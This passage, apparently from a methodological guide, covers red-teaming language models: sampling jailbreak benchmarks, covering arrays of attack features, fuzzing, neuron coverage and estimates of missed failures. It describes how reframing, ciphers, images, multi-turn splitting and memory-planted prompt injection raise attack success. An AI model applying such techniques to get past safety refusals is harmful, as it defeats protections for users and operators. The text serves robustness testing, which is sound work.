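The simplest way to shrink a table without losing whole categories is stratified sampling, in which the tester divides the table into groups, such as harm categories, and draws at random from each. Suppose a table has 1,500 fraud prompts and 500 weapons prompts, and the tester runs 100 of each. If 10 fraud attacks and 2 weapons attacks succeed, the estimated success rate for the whole table is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%. Pooling the 200 results without weights would give 6%.

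Duplicates should be removed before random sampling. A random 50 of AdvBench's 520 requests would cover only about 35 of the 58 behaviours, even if every behaviour had the same number of requests.

A tester who has a record of which attacks broke which requests on earlier targets can also drop any attack that only broke requests the others broke. The usual method is to pick the attack that broke the most requests, then the one that broke the most of those remaining, and so on until no remaining attack would add a new one. If attack A broke requests 1–60, B broke 1–50 and C broke 55–80, the tester keeps A and C. But B may be the only one that works on the next target. In tests by Fang and colleagues, one attack succeeded on every request against Qwen3-14B, on 94% against GPT-5.1 and on none against GPT-OSS-120B. They recommend a small but diverse set of attacks, so it makes sense to keep at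 least one from each family, even if it added nothing on earlier targets.

A tester comparing models wants prompts on which they differ. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, ran four attack methods on HarmBench's 200 standard goals against four small open models. They scored each prompt by how many of the four models it broke. They then selected 500 prompts under each of several rules and tried each selection on ten other models. Two models count as separated if the 95% intervals around their attack success rates do not overlap.

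| Selection rule | Average ASR | Pairs of models separated | Goals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
| Most successful prompts overall | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| Best remaining prompt for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
| Best prompt for each goal, then most successful overall | 80.3% | 34 of 45 | 100% |

Choosing the most successful prompts separated the fewest models, because prompts that break almost every model reveal few differences between them. Random selection did slightly better than any designed rule. In a second experiment with multi-turn attacks, however, the combined rule in the last row separated 36 pairs and random selection 31, so no rule is reliably best for comparing models. The rule that takes each goal in turn fits the company's budget, with one prompt for each of 200 goals, though this smaller sample would separate fewer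 models than 500 prompts did.

All three designed rules give a higher ASR than the pool they select from. A company that reported the 81.8% as the pool's average would overstate that average by almost 29 percentage points.

### What a fixed list does well

Testing a model against a table of known attacks is cheap because someone else has already found the attacks. At a cent a query, 500 ready-made prompts cost $5 per model. Anyone with the list, the settings and the judge can also repeat the test.

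Using the same list of prompts helps most when the company compares two versions of its assistant, because it can compare their results prompt by prompt. Suppose the old version fails on 11 of 200 prompts and the new one on 20. If the prompts were two separate random samples, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. But suppose both versions received the same prompts, and the new one fails on 12 that the old one resisted and resists 3 on which the old one failed. If the versions were equally safe, the 15 changes would split at least this unevenly only 3.5% of the time, so the paired comparison is stronger evidence that the new version is worse on this list.

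Models can keep mostly the same ranking when the prompts are replaced. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark without any of its original prompts, the order reversed in only about four of the 45 pairs of models. The success rates may still change, so a company that changes its list should run both versions of its model on the new list.

### Why a pass usually overstates robustness

Developers can train on any public prompt. The defence in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) was trained on harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, among other sources, so a good score on those lists would be weak evidence of how it handles other requests. Deleting exact copies of test items from the training data does not fully solve the problem, because reworded copies can remain. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that most test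 items in the coding benchmarks it examined had at least one reworded duplicate in the training data. The study did not examine safety prompts, which have been just as public.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case. A model that screens prompts for attacks had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on JailbreakBench's requests, which were new to it. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The paper attributes the gap to memorisation. A change of task may also have contributed, since JailbreakBench's requests are plain harmful questions and the model was built to spot injected instructions.

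Published attacks also tend to become less effective over time, but age alone is a poor predictor of whether an attack will work. Fang and colleagues found that two well-known attacks from 2023 never succeeded against GPT-5.1, while one from October 2025 succeeded 94% of the time. However, an attack from June 2025 also scored zero. Against GPT-OSS-120B, 15 of the 30 attacks never succeeded and the average ASR was only 9%, but one attack succeeded on 82% of requests. That attack was public about six months before the model's release, and a tester whose table lacked it could reasonably have concluded that the model was robust.

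Old attacks can still work against recent models. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling*, trying up to five of the 30 attacks per request, in order of past success, broke 77% of requests on GPT-5.2 and 99% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Testing with a table of known attacks can therefore reveal that a model is vulnerable, even when passing the test wouldn't show that it is safe.

A table of attacks also depends on the instructions given to the people or models who write its prompts. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real red-teaming briefs to name different harms at three levels of detail, then had one model write and refine 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time when the brief named only "physical harm" and 5.3% when it named a specific physical harm, such as making a poison. A table written from the narrower brief would therefore make GLM-5.2 look safer.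 Across the whole experiment, changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model.

Briefs with examples succeeded more often (21.7%, against 14.4% without), but this is weaker evidence because whether a brief had examples depended on which of the five originals it came from, and the originals differed in other ways. A table also cannot rule out harms that nobody asked the writers to look for.

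These biases mostly make the risk look lower than it is. Suppose 70% of real attacks use methods in the table and succeed 1% of the time, while the other 30% use new methods and succeed 20% of the time. The real success rate is 6.7%, but testing only the methods in the table would give 1%. The gap grows further when attackers continue the conversation over several messages. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) points out that HarmBench and AILuminate use single messages by design and so understate the risk from repeated attempts. Cisco sells AI security products, but anyone can check that these benchmarks use single messages.

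### The same request in a different form

A system that has learned to refuse harmful content should refuse it in any form. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* by splitting requests over several messages, turning them into images or translating them, without changing their meaning.

Attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single message and 24.1% of the time when spread over several, but these averages obscure much of the effect. Of the attacks that broke Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread out and 8.3% worked only in a single message. The Opus sample was small, with standard errors of up to 7 points on its success rates. The image tests were larger and showed bigger differences. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed on 3% of typed requests and 72% of requests with the same text shown as a picture, while GPT-4o mini failed on 9%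 of typed requests and 3% of pictures.

Some attacks had low success rates because the models could not read them, rather than because the models were safe. The models correctly understood only 2.8% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions presented as images, which explains most of those failures. A later model that reads better might be easier to attack.

Broomfield and colleagues also built a defence that rewrites each input in plain English and checks whether the model refuses that version. On GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of the two strongest image attacks from 44% to 6%, but raised refusals of harmless inputs from 13% to 17%. The model could often detect the harm once the request was in plain English.

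Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but Golchin and Wetter found an even larger effect on newer ones. They replaced alarming words with neutral ones and moved real people and places into settings such as a game world, while trying to preserve the intent and every useful detail. The average success rate on the pruned AdvBench rose from 3.9% to 87.5%, and for Gemini 3 Pro it rose from 1.9% to 82.6%. A fictional setting is itself a jailbreak technique, so this was more than rewording. GPT-5.1 also wrote the new versions and judged the responses. The figures are therefore stronger as evidence that refusals depend on surface cues than as an estimate of how well a simple paraphrase would work.

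Kaur recommends also reporting, with the main result, how consistent the system is across versions of the same request and how much success rates differ between known and new attacks. The company could measure consistency by running 40 requests in five forms each instead of 200 requests in one form. It would cover fewer harms but learn whether the system still refuses when a request changes form.

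### When a table overstates the failure rate

A table of severe attacks can also make a system look worse than it is in ordinary use. On Scale's 1,849 hacking prompts, the worst of six models, an open-weight one, gave a harmful response 44% of the time, and the two best did so less than 1% of the time. Yet Oathout and colleagues write that the people who ask AI models for security help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. The failure rate per conversation is

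(share of attacks × failure rate on attacks) + (share of other conversations × their failure rate).

If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack like those in the table, a 44% failure rate on attacks adds 44 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations. The table does not measure the second term, and neither does AILuminate's baseline, because the baseline's prompts are potentially harmful even without a jailbreak. The company would need a random sample of real conversations to estimate how often its assistant fails in ordinary use.

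## Covering pairs and triples of attack features

A published table contains only the combinations its writers thought of, so it can have large gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks by target and technique into a grid of 24 cells and places three well-known benchmarks on it. Together, the benchmarks cover six cells, with no overlap.

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, spreads the trials more evenly. The tester can't run all 69,120 combinations in the company's grid, but can try every technique with every language at least once, every language with every input channel, and so on for each pair of features.

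### How a covering array works

The *t-way coverage* of a set of tests is the share of combinations of t feature values that the tests contain:

t-way coverage = combinations of t values in at least one test / all valid combinations of t values.

A *covering array* of strength t is a set of tests with 100% t-way coverage. Strength two is also called pairwise coverage. These measures apply to the features of the attacks, unlike neuron coverage, which measures activity inside the model.

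Four features with three values each allow 81 attacks. The nine below contain every pair of values.

| Test | Technique | Encoding | Language | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role play | Plain text | English | Message |
| 2 | Role play | Cipher | French | File |
| 3 | Role play | Misspelling | Hindi | Web page |
| 4 | Fiction | Plain text | French | Web page |
| 5 | Fiction | Cipher | Hindi | Message |
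| 6 | Fiction | Misspelling | English | File |
| 7 | Persuasion | Plain text | Hindi | File |
| 8 | Persuasion | Cipher | English | Web page |
| 9 | Persuasion | Misspelling | French | Message |

In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs appears exactly once. Each test contains six pairs, so nine tests are just enough to cover all 54. But for any three features, the array contains only 9 of the 27 possible triples. For example, role play, a cipher and English never occur together.

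Such tidy arrays exist only for some numbers of features and values, so many tools build arrays greedily. The program picks a test, crosses off the pairs it contains, then looks for the test that contains the most remaining pairs, and repeats this until no pairs remain. After test 1 above, a test that combines role play, a cipher, French and a file adds six new pairs. Switching the cipher to plain text would add only five, because test 1 already paired role play with plain text.

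Adding features requires few extra tests. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) notes that, for a fixed strength and number of values, a greedy algorithm can keep the number of tests logarithmic in the number of features. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible combinations, but *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an array that covers every pair in six tests.

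Some combinations in the company's grid are impossible. If the tester just deletes the rows that contain them, some possible pairs may go untested, because each row contains 15 pairs and may be the only one with some of them. Serra and colleagues explain that finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so nobody expects a fast method that always finds it. Tools therefore produce arrays that are small enough but not necessarily the smallest.

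### Why pairs might be enough

The case for testing only small combinations comes from records of software failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counted how many conditions each failure required. If a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the count is two.

One source was 15 years of US medical device recalls. Of 342 recalls involving software, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions needed to trigger the fault. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those faults, and none needed more than four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on a NASA spacecraft's planning software, where it found over 80% of some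 kinds of planning fault but only about half of the engine and interface faults.

Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. The US standards agency NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule on its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. But NIST also warns that testing only pairs is not enough, and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) point out that a pairwise array is unlikely to contain any particular combination of four values.

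The records are also limited to failures that someone noticed and could explain. Two-thirds of the recalls were left out because they lacked the necessary detail. Complicated faults are harder to explain, so they may well be more common among those recalls.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that the rule carries over to language models. Kuhn and colleagues limited their argument to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and whose inputs take a small set of values. A chatbot meets neither condition, because an attacker can build up a request over many turns and a single value such as "fraud" covers many different requests.

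Features of a prompt interact. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested all eight combinations of three parts of a role-play prompt on four open models. Two of the parts together produced 38 to 54 percentage points more harmful compliance than either one alone. Adding the third raised compliance by another 12 points. Testing pairs would have caught most of the effect in that experiment, though the prompts had only three parts.

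Results for pairs can also predict results for larger combinations, at least on average. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, altered the inputs of five classifiers, four for images and one for text, with changes such as blur or typos. They measured accuracy under one or two changes at a time and trained a simple model to predict accuracy under three or four. The predicted averages were off by less than 7%. But an accurate average doesn't identify the rare failing input that a tester looking for attacks wants to find.

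None of these studies counts how many features a typical jailbreak needs, so the company should treat the interaction rule as only a reasonable guess for attacks.

### What 200 trials can cover

The company's six features have 740 pairs of values, and each trial contains 15 of them. Pairwise coverage needs at least 120 trials, because the 12 techniques and 10 harm categories form 120 pairs and a trial can contain only one of those. By the same reasoning, three-way coverage needs at least 12 × 10 × 8 = 960 trials, one for every combination of technique, category and language. The budget allows pairwise coverage with up to 80 trials to spare, but it can cover at most 55% of the 6,500 triples.

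Tools may generate more tests than the minimum. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues with 20 inputs of ten values each, the minimum is at least 100 tests, and one tool of the time needed 180. If the budget might shrink partway through, the tester can also order the rows, for example by putting those that cover the most new pairs first. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that testers use ordered sequences when they can run only part of an array.

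The company could make it feasible to cover triples by merging values. With at most five values per feature, the minimum for three-way coverage falls to 125. But one attack type would then have to represent its whole group, such as one cipher for all ciphers. This assumption is risky because near-identical attacks in h4rm3l had uneven results.

Suppose first that the target always responds to an attack in the same way, and that one technique makes it fail in one harm category. A 120-row array is certain to find this fault, while 200 random trials would find it 81% of the time.

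Language models are less predictable. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) warn in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that testing each combination once may not be enough when a model's outputs vary.

If the faulty pair triggers a failure only 30% of the time, the array's single trial misses it with probability 0.7. Each random trial finds it with probability 0.3/120, so the two plans compare as follows:

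120 array rows + 80 random trials: 1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.3/120)^80 = 0.43

200 random trials: 1 − (1 − 0.3/120)^200 = 0.39

The array's advantage has shrunk from 19 percentage points to about three. Under both plans the faulty pair gets 1.67 trials on average, and the array only guarantees it at least one. Random selection also covers most pairs, since 200 random trials contain about 93% of the 740 pairs on average. To find the fault with 90% probability from the array alone, the company would have to run every row seven times, for a total of 840 trials.

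An array still takes no extra effort to run, and it guarantees that every pair is tried. If the tester randomly assigns the real techniques, languages and so on to the array's positions, and no combinations are forbidden, every cell of the grid has the same chance of selection, so the ASR is an unbiased estimate of the equal-weight average. However, the 1.49% upper limit for 200 clean trials doesn't apply, because the rows are not independent draws.

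The spare trials can be used to follow up the best early results instead of being chosen at random. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, were also limited to 200 trials, each a simulated drive. They used 47 to cover all 2,562 pairs of settings, such as car colours and fog, and the other 153 to look for situations on the edge of a collision by searching near the most promising results. This came closer to the edge than 200 random drives did, and following up with a guided search came closer than following up with random variation. The experiment doesn't show how much covering the pairs contributed, because the plans that did so also followed up their best early results.

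### Failures that remain after every test passes

Attack studies can seldom check what a selection of tests missed, because nobody ran the remaining tests. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) ran the full set, but for a problem much milder than an attack. They studied cases where a model can handle either a blurred photograph or a mistyped question, but fails when a user sends both together.

Four small open models answered 1,500 questions about images. There were five kinds of change to the image, such as blur, and five kinds of change to the text, such as typos, each at four strengths. That makes 20 altered images and 20 altered texts per question, which combine into 400 joint conditions. Including the originals and the single changes, the models gave 2.6 million answers.

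The analysis starts with questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. Qwen2.5-VL had 540 such questions and got 28.7% of them wrong under at least one joint condition. The newer Qwen3-VL had 658 and got 25.8% of them wrong. Fewer than 0.6% of the joint answers to these questions were wrong, so average accuracy would have made the models look almost perfect. About a fifth of the questions were answered incorrectly under two or more conditions, roughly five times as many as if the failures had been spread evenly.

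*Residual failure* is the share of cases that pass the chosen tests yet fail under tests that nobody ran:

residual failure = cases that pass the chosen tests but fail elsewhere / cases that pass the chosen tests.

Wan and Wang calculated it for the 25 strongest combinations, which pair each image change with each text change at full strength. Qwen2.5-VL passed all 25 on 448 questions, but failed on 63 of those (14.1%) under a weaker combination. For Qwen3-VL it was 63 of 551 (11.4%). When the tests covered all 100 combinations in which the two strengths match, the shares were still 8.1% and 7.0%. Weaker settings could expose new failures partly because the changes were generated afresh at each strength, so typos might fall in different words.

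The complete results also made it possible to compare methods of choosing 25 tests. The table gives the share of affected questions that each method found.

| Choice of 25 tests | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

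Averaged over 64 designs, the arrays beat random selection by 6 to 15 points, but even the best design did worse on every model than starting with the strongest changes. The arrays and the strongest-first method both try each image change with each text change. The arrays also vary the strengths from row to row to cover pairs that involve strength, so they spend many trials on mild changes. Learning from other models' failures worked better than strongest-first, although the gain for BLIP-2 was within the margin of error.

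Chance explains little of this. When Wan and Wang reran the joint failures of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of correct answers became failures. They also reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, where a grading mistake would matter most, and confirmed 80% of them.

The percentages may not carry over to red teaming. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, the changes were harmless accidents, and a failure was a wrong or badly formatted answer to an ordinary question. The figures also depend on which changes the library contains. With three kinds of image change and three kinds of text change, the tests exposed only about three-fifths as many affected Qwen questions. Strongest-first has no obvious equivalent for attacks, because languages and input channels have no natural order of strength, so a tester would need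 earlier results to know which values are strong.

### Features that nobody listed

A covering array covers only the features its designer chose. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* suggests using the share of untested combinations to help estimate the remaining risk. For the company, 120 well-chosen trials reduce the untested share of pairs to zero, but that figure doesn't reflect how the assistant might respond to an attack that the six features don't describe.

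*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injections using nine properties with two possible values each. The properties include whether the user can see the instruction, whether the attacker splits it across several documents, and whether it waits for a condition before taking effect. Taking the properties two at a time gives 144 possible pairs of values. Nine benchmarks combined missed 19 of these pairs (13%). They missed 15 of the 36 pairs in which both values are the less common ones (42%). A benchmark's size was a poor guide to its coverage, since one benchmark contains 208,095 different attacks but only four scenarios.

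The company's grid has a feature for the input channel but none for delayed or split instructions. Its array could therefore reach 100% pairwise coverage without including any attack that plants an instruction in the assistant's memory for a later conversation. Chang and colleagues describe such an attack against Microsoft's M365 Copilot.

Adding missing properties to existing attacks can reveal new failures. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from an existing benchmark, none of which succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna when it had no added defences. They had a language model rewrite each case so that the injected instruction was conditional, matched the topic of the user's task, and changed only the content of the agent's actions. Some of the rewritten attacks succeeded in their tests.

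Whether a coverage figure tracks a model's errors can depend on a single feature. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 17% as the rotation increased to 90 degrees. They described each image by four features and measured the share of pairs of feature values in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones. This share rose as accuracy fell. The relationship disappeared when they dropped the one feature that was sensitive to rotation, so a tester who had chosen only the other three would have had a coverage figure unrelated to the errors.

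### Refusals that hide other effects

One feature can also prevent a trial from testing the others. Suppose the assistant refuses anything written in a cipher. In a 120-row array with six encodings, about 20 rows use the cipher, and the assistant refuses them all. Each of these rows is the only one that pairs its technique with its harm category. The array includes all 120 of those pairs, but about 20 of them are not effectively tested. Software testers call this *masking*, and it makes the target look more robust than it is.

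Chang and colleagues note that encoding can help an attack slip past a filter, but that a system may also reject text that looks suspicious. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that the tested systems gave unsafe responses to requests for sexual content 20.3% of the time without a jailbreak and 17.7% with one. The jailbreaks may have led the systems to refuse suspicious-looking requests they would otherwise have answered, though they may also have garbled some requests.

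A feature can interfere with an attack without causing a refusal. *AJAR* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, found that giving the target access to tools created some new failures but disrupted attacks that relied on a coherent conversation. Tool access changed which harmful behaviours the attacks could elicit, so a tester who ran every attack with tools switched on could miss failures that occur without them.

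The tester can look for masking by sorting the results by feature value. If every row with a given encoding ends in a refusal, or in a reply that shows the model couldn't read the text, the tester should treat the other pairs in those rows as untested. Rerunning the 20 cipher rows in plain text would test those pairs and use a quarter of the company's 80 spare trials.

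## Fuzzing, coverage measures and the chance of finding something new

Fuzzing makes new attacks by altering old ones, so it can find attacks that no list or grid contains. Software testers developed it to detect crashes and security holes, and red-teamers have adapted it to language models.

### The fuzzing loop

A *fuzzer* is a program that generates test inputs automatically. It picks an input from a pool of existing ones (*seeds*) and makes a random change to it (*mutation*). It then runs the changed input and measures what happened (*feedback*). If the measurement shows something new, the fuzzer adds the changed input to the pool (*retention*), where it can be changed again. The loop repeats until the budget runs out.

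In ordinary software, the feedback is usually *code coverage*, a record of which parts of the program ran. Suppose a program crashes on any file that begins with the characters "BUG!" and checks them one at a time. With 256 possible values per character, a random file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of causing the crash. But when the first character is right, the program moves on to the second check and runs code it had not run before. A fuzzer with coverage feedback keeps that file and mutates it further. If each mutation replaces one of the four characters at random, and the fuzzer always works from its best file, each correct character takes about 1,024 tries and all four take about 4,100.

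Code coverage is of little use for a language model because every prompt runs nearly the same code, whether or not the model refuses. Fuzzers for language models therefore need other feedback, and there are three main candidates.

The most common feedback signal is the judge's verdict. GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues published in 2023, used jailbreak templates written by people as its seeds. A language model mutated them, for example by shortening one or combining two, and a classifier judged the target's responses. Templates that succeeded joined the pool. Until the first success, the fuzzer can't tell from a yes-or-no verdict which templates came closer, whereas a score lets it keep near misses. With either kind of judge, templates wrongly marked as successful also join the pool, and the fuzzer mutates them further.

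A fuzzer can also use output novelty as feedback. It keeps any prompt that produces a new kind of response, even a harmless one, so that it doesn't generate endless variants of one success. The third candidate, neuron coverage, is closest to the original idea because it measures activity inside the model.

A red-team fuzzer has far fewer trials to learn from than a software fuzzer, whatever feedback it uses. In an example from *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs through an image-reading program in 12 hours. At that speed, 200 trials would take about a seventh of a second. At a cent per trial, that many red-team trials as the fuzzer ran inputs would cost $636,000. A company with 200 trials can run perhaps twenty rounds of ten mutations, so its results will depend heavily on the seeds.

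Fuzzing usually gives a higher ASR than the average for the attack space, because the fuzzer spends more trials on families of attacks that have already worked. A run that finds nothing can make the target look more robust than it is, because poor seeds may have kept the fuzzer away from the weak spots. The 1.49% upper limit on ASR after 200 random trials with no successes does not apply to fuzzing or any other adaptive search.

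### Neuron coverage and its critics

A neural network computes its output through many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its *activation*, for every input. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds the threshold in at least one test / all neurons.

Suppose a network has eight neurons. If one test activates neurons 1, 2 and 5 and another activates 2, 5 and 6, together they cover four of the eight neurons, or 50%. A third test that activates only neurons 1 and 6 does not increase coverage.

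Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with DeepXplore, a tool that searched for inputs on which similar networks disagreed while also trying to activate more neurons. They reasoned that inactive neurons might contain untested behaviour, much as lines of code that have never run might contain bugs. Other groups then proposed finer measures. One divides each neuron's usual range into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts neurons pushed outside the range seen in training.

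In 2019, Li and colleagues argued that coverage measures for neural networks could be misleading, because a network does not divide its work among neurons as a program divides it among branches. Dong and colleagues reported the same year that coverage had only a limited correlation with robustness. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing coverage could produce test sets that revealed fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural. Supporters responded with new measures based on how neurons vary together or influence one another. Nearly all of this work concerned image classifiers.

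In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) extended the dispute to language models by testing seven coverage criteria, old and new, on models including BERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama, with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. These models are small and old by current standards, but the experiment included a control that a simple before-and-after comparison lacks.

The group started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. In one, small changes to letters or words left the model's answer unchanged. In the other, similar changes made the answer wrong, as when "medicine" became "medicwne". If coverage tracks failures, adding the misclassified versions to the originals should raise coverage clearly more than adding the correctly classified ones.

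Adding erroneous inputs raised coverage only slightly more than adding correct ones, so almost all of the increase came from adding new inputs of any kind. The paper gives the extra coverage from erroneous inputs as 0.32% in its abstract and 0.28% in its results, and the increases in its table average about 0.23 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where coverage had room to change, so errors do affect coverage, but far too little to help a tester.

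Simple neuron coverage also reached its maximum too easily. At the lowest threshold, the original texts alone activated 100% of BERT's neurons, so the attacks that fooled BERT could not raise the figure. A tester who relied on it would have declared the test complete before running any of those attacks. One newer criterion, based on how neurons vary together, had a different fault. It usually fell when the researchers added adversarial inputs, because inputs close to the existing average reduce the overall variation.

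Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared a varied set of texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of it. One of these sets was larger than the original but less varied. Coverage put the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. In a separate classification test, it tracked the balance of categories in 30 of 33 configurations. Someone with thousands of candidate prompts could therefore use coverage to remove near-duplicates.

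The fuzzer built for the same study kept an altered text if it increased coverage. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated inputs changed the model's answer on classification tasks.

| Feedback | Inputs that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 (15.9%) |
| Simple neuron coverage | 1,604 (16.0%) |
| Neurons above their usual range | 1,801 (18.0%) |
| Neurons above or below their usual range | 1,815 (18.2%) |
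| All three | 2,045 (20.5%) |

The gain from using all three measures together was 4.56 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of its tables.) Simple neuron coverage produced only 15 more adversarial inputs than random mutation, a difference that chance could easily explain. Using all three measures added about four and a half minutes of computing time on classification tasks and more than two hours on generation tasks.

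At these rates, 200 trials would produce about 41 successes instead of 32. The real gain over so few trials would probably be smaller, because the fuzzer needs time to build a useful pool. The study used typos, synonyms and similar small edits, and nobody has shown that the figures hold for jailbreaks. A company that rents its model from another firm usually cannot see the activations, which the fuzzer needs.

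### Why detecting attacks is a different task

An earlier study, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), seems to give neuron coverage much more support. It measured how coverage changed in four open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, when different prompts were added to a set of 1,500 ordinary questions. In the models' attention layers, which relate the words of a prompt to one another, adding 500 paraphrases of questions already in the set raised neuron coverage by an average of 3.2%. Adding 500 plain harmful requests raised it by 6.2%, and adding 500 jailbreak prompts raised it by 15.2%.

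The group then trained a classifier to recognise jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each part of the model. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models. It also recognised 77–100% of attacks of three types that were not in its training data, depending on the attack and the model.

These results are consistent with those of Ren and colleagues, given the different controls. Paraphrases of existing questions should add little coverage, because their subject matter is already in the set. Jailbreak prompts differ from them in topic, length and format as well as in purpose. A closer control would have put harmless requests into the same elaborate templates. Attacks also raised coverage sharply in models without safety training, and Zhou, Li and colleagues suggest that unusual templates may explain part of the difference there. Ren and colleagues used a closer control, with similar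 small edits in both sets, and the difference nearly disappeared.

Even a perfect detector would not show whether a test was adequate. A test is adequate if its results give good reason to expect the model to resist prompts that nobody has tried, but a detector only checks whether the model's activity on a single prompt looks like its activity under known attacks. If the company ran 200 variants of one role-play attack, the detector could flag every one even though the test had covered only a tiny part of the attack space. The classifier also learned to separate jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, not to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed.

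Zhou, Li and colleagues used coverage to guide the generation of attacks. They started with five jailbreaks against Llama 2 and had GPT-4 write ten variants of each in every round. One search carried forward the variant that increased coverage most, while the other chose at random. Over five rounds, the number of successful prompts rose from 6 to 32 with coverage guidance and from 2 to 12 without it. That is a bigger improvement than Ren and colleagues found, but it comes from one model and five starting jailbreaks. Random choice is also a weak baseline. The study did not test a fuzzer that kept the variants with the best judge scores, which would have needed no access to the model's neurons.

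### Testing as species discovery

Without looking inside the model, a tester can also estimate what a test has missed. Böhme's approach treats testing like a wildlife survey. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, but the number of species caught only once gives an idea of how many were missed. In software testing, each input is like an insect, and its species is the kind of behaviour it produces.

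The main quantity is the *discovery probability*, the chance that the next trial shows a kind of behaviour not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

discovery probability ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of trials.

Suppose the company draws 200 attacks at random and sorts the assistant's responses into kinds, such as a plain refusal, a harmless partial answer, or the disclosure of another customer's order. If eight kinds appear exactly once, the estimate is 8/200, or 4%. The company should expect a new kind about once in every 25 further trials.

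To see why this works, imagine shuffling the 200 trials. A trial whose kind appears only once would have been a discovery if it had come last, and no other trial would have been. If all the trials are random draws from the same population, their order makes no difference, so the share of such trials estimates the chance that a last trial shows something new. In symbols, if kind i occurs with probability p_i, the expected value of the estimate after n trials is the sum over all kinds of

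p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n − 1).

Each term is the chance that one trial shows kind i and the other n − 1 do not.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Its simulation draws 2,000 keys from a book in which some keys are much more popular than others. In one run, 802 keys appeared exactly once. Dividing 802 by 2,000 gives an estimated 40.1% chance that the next key drawn will be new. Of the next 1,000 keys drawn, 41.2% were new.

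Estimates from small tests are less precise. A count of eight could easily have been five or eleven, which would have given 2.5% or 5.5%. If no kind appears exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic for any finite test. A cautious tester can use a count of one instead, which gives 0.5% for 200 trials.

Böhme uses a formula from ecology to estimate the number of undiscovered kinds as roughly f1² / (2 × f2), where f1 is the number of kinds seen once and f2 is the number seen twice. If eight kinds have been seen once and four have been seen twice, the estimate is about eight undiscovered kinds. Ecologists treat this estimate as a lower bound because very rare species rarely appear in a sample.

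If none of the 200 attacks succeeded, any success would be a new kind of behaviour, so the success rate can be no higher than the discovery probability. But if the attacks were chosen at random, the 1.49% limit is tighter than the 4% estimate. Good–Turing is more useful when the test has already found failures and the company wants to know how complete its list is. If 12 of the 200 attacks succeeded and three kinds of failure appeared exactly once, the chance that the next trial shows a new kind of failure is about 3/200, or 1.5%.

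### The estimate depends on what counts as a kind

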